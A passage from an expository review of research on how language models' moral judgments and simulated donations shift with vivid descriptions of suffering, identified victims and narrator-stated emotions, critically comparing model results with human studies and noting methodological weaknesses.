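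With 20 dilemmas, a correlation must exceed about 0.45 to be significant at the 5 per cent level. Only OpenHermes and GPT-4o-mini reached that, and we would expect about one of the 22 models to do so by chance. The human figures are also noisy. If equal numbers of people read each of the four versions, 33 people saw each version of a dilemma, so the human shift for any one dilemma has a margin of error of more than 20 points. Even a model that matched people's true responses perfectly would therefore get a correlation well below 1, so the low correlations are weaker evidence of a mismatch than they seem.

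The mismatch between models and people differed by dilemma. In one about whether to ban a controversial user from a social media platform, some GPT-4 and Claude models went from always refusing the rule-breaking option to always choosing it when the text mentioned "sleepless nights and anxiety". In dilemmas about assisted death, the pattern was reversed. Descriptions of agony changed people's answers but not those of most models, which Sauter and Schirmer attribute to safety training. When a soldier had orders to stand down while civilians were in danger, all three variants changed people's answers a lot and models' answers hardly at all. The researchers think this comes from training models to follow instructions.

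Part of the difference may come from how often people and models chose to break the rule in the base version. In some cases almost everyone did, so vivid details could not raise the human rate much further. The models' rate started lower, so it could rise more.

### Other explanations for the shift

As with any emotional framing, the models may be responding to new facts in the vivid text. The emotional variant of the hostage story adds a recording, from which the reader learns that the hostages are alive, terrified and perhaps in immediate danger. Sleepless nights and anxiety are harms too. Sauter and Schirmer told GPT-4o to keep the core outcomes the same, but that instruction still allowed such details.

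The researchers acknowledge that the experiment has no neutral rewrite of equal length. This matters less than it would with one or two dilemmas, because accidents of wording should push some verdicts toward rule-breaking and others away from it, and so are unlikely to produce a consistent rise across 138 separately written variants. Length also explains the overall pattern poorly. The emotional variants average 49 words and the base dilemmas 36, but the relational variants average only 38 and still raised rule-breaking.

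A more plausible explanation is that the vivid description hints at the answer the writer wants. Someone who adds a sentence about the hostages' screams, but nothing about the man who would die, seems to want the hostages saved. A model could pick up on this and answer accordingly. Some verdicts on the Reddit disputes also changed after small hints about who was to blame.

Vividly describing the harm that breaking the rule would cause, as well as the harm it would relieve, would help separate these explanations. Every emotional variant in Contextual MoralChoice describes only suffering that breaking the rule would relieve, so a model that responded to the victims would show the same shift as one that became readier to act whenever a story sounded urgent. If a description of the gang leader begging for his life made the model less willing to kill him, as Bartels's descriptions did with people,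 a general readiness to act could not explain the change, though extra facts and hints still could.

Sauter and Schirmer ran their main experiment with extended reasoning off, then repeated it with reasoning on for two models. The emotional shift fell from 3.7 to 3.1 points in GPT-5.1 and from 6.8 to 6.3 in Qwen3-8B. In Bartels's experiment, students who preferred deliberation to intuition approved of more sacrifices, and this link was strongest for the vivid dilemmas (a correlation of 0.47, against 0.20 for the standard ones). He took this as support for the idea that some people use reasoning to override a strong feeling. Reasoning did not noticeably override the emotional shift in these two models, but two models are too few to generalise from, and GPT-5.1's shift was already small.

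### Turning the shift up and down inside one model

Sauter and Schirmer also tried to control the shift through activation steering, using the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1. Each layer of the model represents each word it reads as a long list of numbers. The researchers recorded these numbers at the end of a base dilemma and at the end of its emotional variant, then subtracted one list from the other. This should largely cancel out what the two texts have in common, leaving a direction that represents the difference.

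They averaged these differences over 106 dilemmas, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the emotional text had made Llama more willing to break the rule and none to those in which it hadn't. They then tested the averaged direction on 32 other dilemmas. As Llama read a new emotional variant, they added the direction to its internal numbers to strengthen the shift toward breaking the rule, or subtracted it to weaken that shift.

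Steering worked in both directions. According to the fitted line, the emotional variants raised rule-breaking by about 2 points without steering and by about 15 points at the strongest amplifying setting. At the strongest muting setting, Llama broke the rule about 11 points less often in the emotional variants than in the unsteered base dilemmas. This goes well beyond muting, since a model that ignored the vivid details would show no shift.

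The direction also raised rule-breaking by about 13 points in the base dilemmas, which contain no vivid text. So it could represent something like sensitivity to suffering, or equally a general push towards the rule-breaking option. The second possibility is hard to rule out because the researchers weighted the direction towards cases in which rule-breaking had increased. It also isn't a direction for a particular emotion, such as fear, of the kind other researchers have looked for inside models.

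Side effects on other tasks suggest that the direction isn't specific to vivid wording. Sauter and Schirmer report a modest drop of 1 to 3 percentage points on general benchmarks. One of these, ETHICS, tests moral judgment in five areas, and its average fell from 65.5 to 62.8 per cent at the strongest muting setting. Accuracy in one area, everyday moral judgments, fell much further, from 70.8 to 58.6 per cent. The average fell less because accuracy in two of the other areas stayed at about 50 per cent at every setting, and in the remaining two it barely changed. A developer who used this method to make a model less impressionable could also make it worse at recognising ordinary wrongdoing.

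Instructing the model is a simpler way to get a similar effect. The researchers also told Llama either to keep a professional distance from the emotional aspects of a case or to give the visible distress considerable weight. Strong steering changed the emotional shift more than these instructions did, and its strength was easier to adjust. They steered only one small model, so we don't know whether the method would work as well in a large one.

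### Whether a model should respond to vivid suffering

Sauter and Schirmer set out three views of how a model ought to behave, and leave the choice between them open.

The researchers think one proposed approach, having models decline to judge moral dilemmas at all, is inadequate. It avoids biased or harmful advice, but people can get round refusals by rephrasing their requests, and a model that helps with real decisions can't avoid every moral question.

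Another view is that a model should apply its rules consistently, however someone tells the story. This suits institutions that have to treat like cases alike, and the researchers give the example of a legal system. But a very rigid model may ignore differences that matter, such as whether an act is routine or urgently necessary. The model could ask clarifying questions, but it would still need values to weigh the answers. An organisation might supply those values as a written policy, but Sauter and Schirmer doubt that individual users could write out a complete moral framework.

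The remaining view is that a model should weigh the details of a situation much as people do. But people disagree, so it is unclear which of them a model should follow, and the researchers warn against treating human judgment as an ideal. They also think that present models only imitate human sensitivity, by reacting to salient words without understanding why the details matter. The evidence for this is thin. A model that responds to different cases than people do might be reacting to words, but it might also be applying different priorities or following safety training that covers assisted death but not social media bans.

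The views conflict less than they seem to, because even a strictly consistent model can take account of new facts, such as a patient's agony. They disagree about vivid wording that adds no new facts. A chatbot has more reason to resist such wording than a bystander who can see everyone involved, because the chatbot's user chooses which details to include. Someone who wants permission to read a partner's messages can describe weeks of sleepless nights and leave out how the partner would feel.

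## One named child against millions in need

A charity raising money for famine relief can describe one hungry child or report how many million people need food. The identifiable victim effect is the tendency to give more to one described individual than to a group with the same need that is described only by statistics. As with the vivid accounts of hostages and patients, the writer influences the reader's sympathy by choosing what to describe. But donating doesn't kill anyone or break a rule, so an aversion to direct harm can't explain the answers.

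Small, Loewenstein and Slovic ran the best-known experiment in *Sympathy and callousness* (2007). They paid people at a Pennsylvania university five one-dollar bills for completing a survey, then handed them a letter asking for a donation to Save the Children. Some letters had a picture of Rokia, a seven-year-old girl from Mali who faced severe hunger. Others gave statistics, such as the three million children affected by food shortages in Malawi. People whose letter featured Rokia gave $2.83 on average, while those whose letter gave statistics donated $1.17, an effect size of roughly 0.9 (Cohen's d).

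Before the letter, half of the 121 participants read a short lesson explaining that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. On average, they gave Rokia $1.36 and the statistical victims $1.26. The lesson led people to give similar amounts in both cases, but only by making them less generous to Rokia. Small and colleagues point out that there is no correct amount to give, so we can't say whether people normally give too much to the one child or too little to the many.

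The two letters differ in more than the number of victims. Rokia's letter promises that the money will go to her and change her life, while the other doesn't say what a donation would achieve. Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*, had already noted that identifying victims usually adds information about them, and people may respond to that information. To avoid this problem, they ran an experiment in which a housing charity's appeal said that a needy family either "has been selected" or "will be selected" for a new house, and revealed nothing else about the family. People gave more when the charity had already made its choice.

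Kogut and Ritov (2005), in *The "Identified Victim" Effect*, tested whether identifying victims also increases donations to groups. They told 247 Israeli students about either one sick child or eight, whose treatment would cost 1.5 million shekels in total. Students offered an average of 84 shekels to a single child with a name, age and picture, and 47 to a single child without them. For groups of eight, identification made almost no difference, with averages of 43 shekels with these details and 44 without.

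### Whether people really show the effect

Later evidence points to a much smaller effect. A 2016 meta-analysis of 41 comparisons found an average correlation of 0.05 between identifying victims and giving. For two groups of equal size, a small correlation corresponds to a d about twice as large, so the average d was about 0.10. When the identified victim was a single person, the correlation was 0.10, or a d of about 0.20.

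Maier and colleagues then repeated the experiment on Rokia and found no effect. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records the attempt as failed, with an estimated effect of zero. The upper end of the 95 per cent interval corresponds to a d of only about 0.11. Maier and colleagues also reanalysed the 2016 meta-analysis, found signs that journals had favoured positive results, and estimated the correlation at 0.002 after correcting for this bias. Kogut and Ritov's result also failed to appear in a close replication with 1,835 Americans, in which neither identifying the children nor describing one child instead of eight affected how much people said they would give.

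These failures make it harder to compare models with people. A model that gives more to Rokia matches the participants in the famous experiment and the many articles and books that describe it, but it may not match most people.

### Sixteen models with five dollars each

In *Narrative over Numbers*, Raiyan (2026) gave 16 models versions of these appeals in ten experiments and collected 51,955 usable answers. The prompt told the model that it had just earned $5 for completing a survey and could donate any whole number of dollars. The model then rated its own feelings about the appeal and briefly explained its choice. In nine of the ten experiments, the prompt also told the model that it was taking part in a behavioural economics study and should answer "as a person would". A model that follows this instruction is partly predicting what a person would do, and it could easily base that prediction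 on the published finding.

In the basic experiment, Raiyan reports average donations of $4.06 to a named child and $3.79 to the statistical victims, a d of 0.223. This average effect across models is about the same size as the published human effect for single victims, which the meta-analysis reported as a correlation of 0.10, equivalent to a d of about 0.20. Raiyan gives the 0.10 as a d, and so describes the models' effect as about twice the human one. If the true human effect is close to zero, the models do exaggerate it, though not by the factor of two he gives.

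The models' average is also uncertain. An appendix splits the same 3,726 answers by temperature, and its averages for the named child are $3.62 at temperature 0 and $3.52 at 0.7. Both are well below $4.06, so they can't average out to it. Combined, the appendix figures give a gap of 17 cents and a d of about 0.13. Raiyan says he gave each model equal weight when pooling, which may explain part of the discrepancy.

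The average hides large differences between models. The table shows ten of the sixteen.

| Model | Named child | Statistics | d overall | d at temperature 0 | d at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | $4.36 | $3.18 | 1.56 | 0.20 | undefined |
| GPT-OSS-120B | $4.72 | $3.12 | 1.55 | −0.39 | 2.64 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | $5.00 | $4.01 | 1.38 | 2.73 | 1.14 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | $5.00 | $4.13 | 1.00 | 0.68 | 1.11 |
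| DeepSeek V3 | $4.32 | $3.61 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Grok 4 | $4.29 | $3.89 | 0.40 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $5.00 | $5.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | $2.95 | $3.00 | −0.30 | −0.68 | 0.00 |
| DeepSeek R1 | $2.80 | $3.10 | −0.43 | 0.00 | −0.53 |
| GPT-5.2 | $3.27 | $3.95 | −0.85 | 0.44 | −1.57 |

Raiyan calls the models at the top "hyper-empathic" and attributes their large effects to training that rewards helpful, warm answers. He thinks those at the bottom favour larger numbers of victims because they reason in a more utilitarian way. However, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, also reasons before it answers, yet it has one of the largest positive effects.

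Gemini 2.5 Flash and the small Llama 3 8B Instruct gave $5 every time, so no effect could appear in their results. Victims may still influence their judgments in other ways. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested a related bias, the tendency to think someone has a better moral character because they have been a victim. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the largest bias of the models tested, at 1.9 points on a nine-point scale, while DeepSeek V3.1 had a bias of 0.5 points, close to that of people.

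### How few different answers lie behind the ranking

The ranking at both ends of the table is fragile. Kimi's result comes from only 35 answers. GPT-5.2 favoured the named child at temperature 0 and the statistical victims at 0.7, and GPT-OSS-120B did the opposite. Raiyan suggests that such models have competing training objectives, and that the temperature determines which one shapes the answer.

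The published averages suggest a simpler explanation. Raiyan used five versions of each appeal, with a different child in each version of the first kind. At temperature 0.7, most models (13 in all) answered each kind of appeal 50 times in these comparisons. Their averages could have fallen on any multiple of two cents, but every one is a multiple of 20 cents. We would see this if a model gave the same answer to a given text in all ten runs. The effect sizes I can check, such as GPT-5.2's −1.57, fit the same pattern.

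If so, each model's result at a given temperature depends on ten different answers, five for each kind of appeal, and more runs of the same texts would not have helped. GPT-5.2's one-dollar preference for the statistical victims at temperature 0.7 would then have a p-value of about 0.06, and its change of direction between temperatures could easily be chance. Claude Opus 4.6's negative effect would come from a single text. Its figures are consistent with giving $3 to everyone except one of the five children, who got $2 at temperature 0. Its overall d of −0.30 is a difference of five cents.

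### Llama 3 before and after instruction tuning

Raiyan's main evidence that later training strengthens the effect is a comparison between two versions of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters. The effect size (d) was 0.47 in the base model and 1.38 in the instruction-tuned version. He attributes the increase to reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the answers people prefer, but acknowledges that the two versions may differ in other ways.

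The base model gave the named child 86 cents more than the statistical victims ($3.11 versus $2.25), and the tuned model gave the child 99 cents more ($5.00 versus $4.01). Although the gap grew by only 13 cents, d nearly tripled, mainly because the tuned model's answers varied much less. Low variation also inflated d for text-davinci-003. Tuning clearly made the model more generous, but these figures don't show that it became much more partial to a named child. The $5 limit could have masked a larger gap, since the tuned model always gave the child the maximum.

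The smaller Llama 3 pair doesn't settle the question. The tuned version gave $5 to everyone, and the base version often failed to answer in the required format. Its few usable answers favour the statistical victims in the main results but the named child in the appendix. One pair of models from one company would be weak evidence for a general claim about training, even if the difference in dollars were large.

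### What instructions to reason did to the gap

Deliberate thought seemed to reduce people's giving to the named child. Raiyan expected a chain of thought to do the same in models, so he added one of three instructions, or none, to the prompt. The results cover 8,238 answers.

| Instruction | Named child | Statistics | Gap | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3.00 | $2.83 | $0.17 | 0.15 |
| Standard | $3.26 | $2.84 | $0.42 | 0.41 |
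| Empathetic | $3.51 | $3.22 | $0.29 | 0.28 |
| Utilitarian | $3.15 | $3.23 | −$0.08 | −0.05 |

The standard instruction more than doubled the gap. The empathetic instruction, which told the model to think about the victims' feelings and daily suffering, raised donations to both kinds of victim but widened the gap less than the standard one did. Only the utilitarian instruction, which was about lives saved per dollar, removed the gap, mostly by raising donations to the statistical victims by 40 cents. In Small's experiments, by contrast, deliberation had lowered donations to Rokia.

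Raiyan attributes the standard result to "emotional scaffolding", in which each sentence of the model's reasoning builds on the sympathy in the one before. This is a conjecture, since he didn't analyse the models' written reasoning, though he says someone should.

It is unclear whether most of the models reasoned before choosing. The prompt asked them to think step by step before answering, but required an exact format that began with the donation and ended with the explanation. A model that followed the format would state the amount first, so its written explanation couldn't have influenced the amount. Some models reason in a separate hidden passage, but they can do that without the instruction. The wording of the instruction may therefore have changed the donations without causing any extra reasoning.

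That wording also suggests another explanation. The "standard" instruction asked about the impact of the donation, how many people it could help and the most effective use of the money, rather than simply asking the model to think step by step. The appeal for the named child states that the gift will change her life for the better, while the statistical appeal mentions no result. A model told to consider impact will find it in the child's appeal, so the gap could widen without any increase in sympathy. To test this, an experimenter could add the same promise to the statistical appeal and see whether the standard instruction still widens the gap.

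### Feelings, arithmetic and a lesson about the bias

Small and colleagues also tried to get some people to rely on feeling and others on calculation. Some participants wrote down the feeling that words such as "baby" gave them, and others solved arithmetic problems. Participants gave Rokia $2.34 after the feeling exercise and $1.19 after the arithmetic, while they gave the statistical victims about $1.50 after either one.

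Raiyan gave models similar exercises and found a smaller difference in the same direction. Models gave the named child $3.35 after the feeling exercise and $2.84 after the arithmetic, while their donations to the statistical victims barely changed. Neither experiment included a group that did no exercise, but other experiments in the same two articles suggest what one would have given. In two of Small's studies, people who did neither exercise gave Rokia $2.83 and $2.38, so the arithmetic probably accounts for most of the difference in humans. Models that did neither gave the child $3.00 and $2.94, which suggests that the feeling exercise accounts for most of the difference in models.

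The lesson about the bias widened the gap between the models' donations to the named child and to the statistical victims from 36 to 54 cents. Donations to the child didn't change, while those to the statistical victims fell by 18 cents. In people, the lesson closed the gap because they gave less to Rokia, the named child. Raiyan presents the models' result as a close match to the human one, but the two are similar only in that total giving fell.

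He also stresses that the models knew about the effect, since 94.5 per cent of answers to a follow-up question showed this. But the question named the effect and asked whether the model was aware of it, so a model could easily have just said "yes". Even a model that understood the effect might not have known what to do about it, because the lesson didn't describe the bias as a mistake and each prompt contained only one appeal. In another experiment, the models were told that the bias was irrational and that they should be consistent, yet the gap remained (d = 0.27). Those models also saw only one appeal, so they had no other donation to be consistent with.

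Raiyan's summary of ways to reduce the bias conflicts with these results in several places.

- For the lesson, it lists a fall in d from 0.35 to 0.19. The dollar figures imply a rise, from about 0.36 to about 0.55. The lesson's effect on donations to the statistical victims also had a size of 0.19, so that number may have ended up in the wrong place.
- For the arithmetic exercise, it lists a fall from 0.51 to 0.08 relative to a baseline, but the experiment had no baseline. In the text, 0.51 is the difference between the two exercises for the named child alone. The averages imply a gap of about 50 cents after the feeling exercise and less than 10 cents after the arithmetic.
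- For showing both appeals together, it lists a fall from 0.14 to 0.07. The second number compares the child alone with the child shown beside the statistics, so it doesn't measure a preference between them.

When models had to divide $5 between Rokia and a general fund for the food crisis, they gave Rokia $2.47 and the fund $1.28, and kept the rest. Presenting both causes together didn't remove the preference for Rokia. In Small's version, people gave $2.38 when they saw only Rokia's picture and $1.43 when they also saw the statistics.

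### Names, ages and life stories

A name by itself seems to have little effect on how much models donate. In one experiment, Raiyan built up the description of a child in six steps. Adding the child's age raised donations by 38 cents, the largest increase. Adding her sex, name and home town then lowered them to $3.27, and a full life story brought them back up to $3.62. Raiyan calls the dip "demographic detail fatigue", but the term doesn't explain it. In Kogut and Ritov's study, students offered least to a child described only by age, but the differences between the partial descriptions were not significant.

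The life stories also contain medical facts. The full version says Rokia weighs 28 pounds, which the shorter versions leave out, so a donor who gives more after reading it may be responding to how ill she is. The same problem affects the experiment with the largest effects, in which children came from Appalachia, Moldova or Mali. The named children were dangerously underweight and in hospital, while the matching statistics described poverty and lack of care across a whole region. The gap in donations was $1.20 for Appalachia and $1.00 for Mali, several times larger than in the basic experiment. No single figure describes the size of the effect in models, because it depends so much on what the text about the child contains.

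The models gave the named American child 28 cents more than the named Malian child. Much of this difference comes from GPT-OSS-20B, which gave $4.53 to the American child and $2.76 to the Malian child.

### From one child to three million

Raiyan found that donations fell from $3.29 for one child to $2.38 for three million, a drop of 28 per cent. Psychophysical numbing, in which each additional victim adds less concern than the one before, would not produce this drop alone, because donations would still rise, though ever more slowly, as the number of victims grew. The result is closer to compassion fade, in which a larger group receives less help than one person. *Helping one or helping many?*, a meta-analysis covering 13,259 people, also found a negative effect of group size.

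The number of victims explained only about 6 per cent of the variation in the models' donations. Llama 3 70B's donations fell steeply as the number rose, while those of Qwen3 235B and IBM's Granite didn't depend on it. The single child also had a name and an age ("A child named Amara, aged 6"), which the 100,000 children couldn't have, so part of the fall may be the identifiable victim effect again. Including a single unnamed child would have separated that effect from the effect of the number.

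With smaller groups, the models didn't reproduce Kogut and Ritov's pattern, in which identification raised donations to a single child but not to a group. A full description raised the models' donations to a single child from $3.33 to $3.59, and to a group of eight from $3.13 to $3.59. The large replication found no effect of either kind in people, so this difference is better evidence that the models weren't copying the published result than that they differ from people.

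### Reported distress and the size of the donation

In Kogut and Ritov's experiments, people who reported more distress gave somewhat more, with a correlation of 0.30 for hypothetical donations and 0.23 for real ones. Ratings of sympathy and compassion didn't predict giving. Raiyan looked for the same link in models by estimating how much of the effect of identification passes through reported feelings. For distress, the estimate multiplies how much identification raises distress by how much donations rise with each extra point of distress. Distress accounted for 0.111 of the total effect of 0.41, or 27 per cent, and empathy for another 6 per cent.

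Raiyan concludes that distress drives the models' generosity more than empathy does, as in people. But a model's distress rating is a number it writes in response to the prompt. The models gave these ratings after donating, so they could have chosen numbers that suited the amounts they had already given. In Kogut and Ritov's experiment with real money, participants gave their ratings before donating, and the ratings were still linked to giving. Reversing the order would be an easy check for models. The ratings would still be text, though, and finding out whether anything inside the model corresponds to them takes other methods.

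The link between feelings and donations also differs in strength between appeals. Among people who hadn't read the lesson, the correlation was 0.55 for Rokia and 0.39 for the statistical victims. In models the order was reversed, at 0.35 for the named child and 0.59 for the statistics. Raiyan cautions that the $5 limit may explain this, because donations that are nearly all at the maximum have little room to vary with feelings.

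### When giving the same amount is reasonable

Raiyan describes the equal donations to one child and to eight as "perfect quantity neglect", meaning that the number of victims had no effect on the amount the models gave. Whether this is a mistake depends on what the money buys. If $5 feeds one child for a week under either appeal, the number of other hungry children is no reason to give more or less. If a fixed sum would save either one child or all eight, as in Kogut and Ritov's story, a dollar given to the group does eight times as much good. Raiyan's version mentions "adequate funding" but no specific sum, so it doesn't establish which situation applies.

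*Seven (weak and strong) helping effects systematically tested* (Erlandsson, 2021) avoids this ambiguity by testing people's preferences both when two projects were equally efficient and when one was more efficient. If a prompt stated how efficient each project was, a model that still favoured the named child when this meant saving fewer lives would be making a clearer error.

The same reasoning can't excuse giving less as the number of victims grows. As *Compassion fade and the challenge of environmental conservation* argues, knowing about people who can't be helped should not reduce aid to those who can. A $5 donation still feeds someone in a famine, even though a donor might object that it makes a visible difference to one child and none to the famine.

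Raiyan recommends that organisations using models to assess grants or aid requests instruct the models to consider impact per dollar and the number of beneficiaries. That instruction removed the gap in his experiment, mainly because the model gave the statistical victims money it could otherwise have kept. An aid agency with a fixed budget would have to take that money from another cause. The experiment in which models divided $5 between Rokia and the general fund is closer to the agency's problem, but it didn't include the utilitarian instruction.

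## Moral stories whose narrator says what they feel

Saim and Jiang (2026), in *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, tested whether a narrator's stated feelings change how acceptable models find an act. For example, someone who buys a purebred puppy from a breeder instead of adopting a shelter dog might mention feeling joy or remorse at the time, which tells the reader something about the buyer but changes nothing for the puppy or the shelter. Saim and Jiang conclude that positive emotions make models more lenient and negative ones make them harsher, and that people don't show this pattern. The effect on models holds best for the two smallest they tested, and the comparison with people relies on four annotators.

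### Adding a feeling to a sentence

Most of the stories are one-sentence situations from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. Saim and Jiang took them from Social-Chem-101, which includes an estimate, on a scale from 0 to 4, of how widely people agree about each act. The main analysis uses the 4,678 situations that score below 3, which they call contested. They also used 1,008 claims from the ETHICS benchmark about what someone deserves.

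For each situation, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 picked one of six positive emotions (compassion, gratitude, joy, love, pride or relief) and one of six negative ones (anger, disgust, embarrassment, fear, remorse or sadness). It added each emotion to the sentence using one of four templates: "Feeling joy, …", "Out of compassion, …", "In my anger, …" or an adverb such as "proudly". It was not allowed to give a reason for the feeling. Seven models, including GPT-5.1, rated the original and both emotional versions from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

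The emotional versions differ from the originals in more than emotion. For example, the original "completely cutting my teenage daughter from the internet" became "Feeling relief, I completely cut my teenage daughter from the internet" in the positive version. This also turned a fragment into a first-person report of something already done, and changes of narrative voice can alter verdicts by themselves. There was no neutral version, such as "Feeling hungry, I …", so the fairest comparison is between the two emotional versions, which usually have the same form. The last column below gives the difference between them, calculated from the published shifts.

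| Model | Shift, positive emotion | Shift, negative emotion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | +1.21 | −1.15 | 2.36 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | +0.92 | −0.52 | 1.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.47 | −0.45 | 0.92 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | +0.79 | +0.12 | 0.67 |
| Qwen-3-30B | +0.64 | +0.15 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.12 | −0.24 | 0.36 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | −0.12 | −0.17 | 0.05 |

Only four of the seven models became more lenient under positive emotions and harsher under negative ones. GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen-3-30B became slightly more lenient even under negative emotions, and Gemini-3-Flash became slightly harsher even under positive ones. All seven rated the positive version higher than the negative one, but for Gemini the difference is negligible.

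Individual ratings also moved a lot in both directions, which the averages don't show. When the narrator expressed negative emotions, Llama-3.1-8B's rating changed by three points or more in over a fifth of situations, although its average fell by only half a point. Some of this may be ordinary variation between runs, even at the low temperature used (0.2). Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this variation by having their models rate the unchanged stories repeatedly, but Saim and Jiang didn't.

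Saim and Jiang report that more capable models are less susceptible, and in both the Llama and Qwen families, the larger model did shift less. But Sauter and Schirmer found that vivid accounts of suffering moved larger models more. The two results may be compatible, because a vivid account usually adds facts about the people who would be helped, while a phrase like "feeling joy" adds very little. Larger models might respond more to the facts and less to the emotion word. Neither experiment tested this, and each included only a few large models.

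### A prompt that expects a change

The article describes the three ratings as independent, but according to its appendix, the rating prompt contained all three versions of a situation. It also instructed the model to consider "how much the moral acceptability changes with emotions added" and to write a sentence comparing the emotional version with the original. These instructions strongly imply that the ratings should differ.

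A person asking a chatbot for advice would normally send only one version of their story, so the shifts in ordinary use could be smaller than those in the table. The prompt might also explain part of the difference between models, if smaller models responded more literally to its mention of emotion. Showing each version in a separate call, with no mention of emotion, would test both possibilities.

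The effect also appears in situations where most people agree. Compared with contested situations, Llama-3.1-8B shifted more (+1.18 and −0.87) and Qwen-3-8B somewhat less (+0.97 and −0.64). Other changes of wording mostly alter verdicts on ambiguous cases. The prompt could have contributed to this result as well, since a model told to look for an effect of emotion may find one in clear cases too.

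### Why remorse helps and relief hurts

The models judged acts more acceptable when the narrator expressed remorse, a negative emotion, and tended to judge them less acceptable when the narrator expressed relief, a positive one. Saim and Jiang suggest that people often forgive a narrator whose remorse acknowledges a wrong, whereas relief implies that the narrator had expected trouble and so knew the act was questionable. On this reading, both emotions reveal a guilty conscience, but a relieved narrator is glad to have got away with the act rather than sorry for it.

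Remorse largely explains why two models became more lenient under negative emotions. When Saim and Jiang excluded remorse, Qwen-3-30B's average shift fell from +0.15 to −0.38 and GPT-OSS-20B's from +0.12 to −0.04. If the six negative emotions were equally common, the averages with and without remorse imply that it raised ratings in all seven models, from 0.4 points in Qwen-3-8B to 2.8 in Qwen-3-30B.

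Relief had a less consistent effect. By the same calculation, it lowered ratings in five models but raised them in GPT-OSS-20B and, by about a point, in Qwen-3-8B. Qwen-3-8B seems to have treated relief much like any other pleasant feeling. Pride and joy also lowered ratings in some models, perhaps because someone who is proud of a dubious act seems callous. Compassion raised ratings the most.

GPT-5.1's choice of emotions makes these comparisons harder to interpret. Saim and Jiang say that the pipeline used each emotion uniformly, but it also matched emotions to situations, and remorse fits an act that already looks bad. A story rated 1 or 2 can rise much further than it can fall, so remorse could appear to raise ratings partly because it was added to stories with low ratings. Assigning the emotions at random would remove this problem, though it would produce some strange sentences.

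GPT-5.1 wrote the stories and was also one of the models tested. It was instructed to choose emotions that would create a strong moral contrast. If it succeeded by its own standards, its ratings should have changed a lot, but they changed less than those of every other model except Gemini. So there is no sign that the double role exaggerated GPT-5.1's own result. It could still have affected the comparison with the other models, which were judging stories written by a competitor. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva avoided this problem by not using the model that rewrote their posts to judge them.

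### Claims about what someone deserves

The ETHICS claims come in groups of four that differ only in the reason given. The benchmark labels two of the reasons as reasonable and two as unreasonable. In one group, the narrator says she is justified in expecting her boyfriend to take her to dinner. The four reasons below are real, but the ratings are invented.

| Reason | Label | Original | Feeling joy | Feeling sadness |
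|---|---|---|---|---|
| It's our anniversary | Reasonable | 6 | 7 | 4 |
| It's my birthday | Reasonable | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| His brother passed away | Unreasonable | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| I cheated on him | Unreasonable | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Gap between the two averages | | 4 | 3 | −0.5 |

The gap is the average rating of the reasonable claims minus the average rating of the unreasonable ones. A *contrast collapse* happens when an emotion reduces the gap's absolute value. A *contrast flip* happens when the gap changes sign. In this example, joy causes a collapse because the gap shrinks from 4 to 3. Sadness also causes a collapse, and it causes a flip because the unreasonable claims now have the higher average. A flip can also occur without a collapse, as when the gap goes from 1 to −2.

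Under negative emotions, the gap flipped in 20 per cent of the 252 groups for Llama-3.1-8B, 19 per cent for Qwen-3-8B and 16 per cent for GPT-OSS-20B. The rate was 7 per cent for Llama-3.3-70B, 4 per cent for Qwen-3-30B and Gemini-3-Flash, and 3 per cent for GPT-5.1. Positive emotions produced similar rates, except for Llama-3.1-8B, at 11 per cent.

The models gave ratings, not yes-or-no answers, so the abstract is misleading when it describes this as reversing binary moral judgments in up to 20 per cent of cases. If the original gap was small, changing one rating by a single point can cause a flip. The definition also counts cases where the model originally preferred the unreasonable claims and the emotion corrected the order. Reporting how many groups each model ordered correctly, with and without emotion, would have been more informative.

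Collapse is even less informative, because any reduction in the gap counts, however slight, and random variation alone would produce many collapses. The limits of the rating scale would also produce them. A positive emotion can't raise a claim already rated 6 or 7 by much, but it can raise one rated 2, and this narrows the gap even if the model responds to the emotion in the same way each time. The results fit this explanation, since positive emotions generally moved the unreasonable claims more and negative emotions moved the reasonable ones more. Gemini had the highest collapse rate of all under negative emotions, at 58 per cent, but almost none of its gaps flipped.

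All four claims in a group also received the same pair of emotions, whether or not the emotions fit. For example, a woman who feels joy sounds normal if she expects dinner because it is her anniversary, but heartless if she expects it because her boyfriend's brother has died. A model that rated her claim lower in the second case would be making a sensible distinction.

### Four annotators and a hundred stories

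For the human comparison, four annotators rated 100 of the Reddit situations in all three versions. The shifts below are calculated from their average ratings.

| Annotator | Positive emotion | Negative emotion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.31 | −0.26 |
| 2 | +0.47 | +0.31 |
| 3 | −0.05 | +0.08 |
| 4 | +0.08 | +0.85 |
| Average | +0.20 | +0.25 |

On average, annotators rated the acts slightly more acceptable when the narrator expressed either kind of emotion. Saim and Jiang conclude that people don't show the systematic shifts that models do, and that they may treat a negative feeling as a sign of extenuating circumstances. But most of the rise under negative emotions comes from annotator 4, and without that person the average shift is only +0.04.

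Four annotators are too few to show much about people in general, however many stories they rate. If we treat them as a random sample, the 95 per cent interval for the average human shift runs from about −0.2 to 0.6 under positive emotions and from about −0.5 to 1.0 under negative ones. Qwen-3-8B's shifts of +1.21 and −1.15 are well outside those ranges, so it probably reacts more strongly than people do. The shifts for GPT-5.1, Gemini-3-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B are inside both ranges. Annotator 1 also showed the supposedly non-human pattern, and more strongly than GPT-5.1 did.

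The average for negative emotions also combines feelings that may shift ratings in opposite directions. All four annotators, like the models, rated acts as more acceptable when the narrator felt remorse. They disagreed about anger, which shifted their ratings by between −1.1 and +0.6. If the emotions were equally common, each annotator saw only about 17 stories per emotion, so some of this disagreement may be noise. The agreement on remorse is also based on little data, but it suggests that people share the models' most surprising response.

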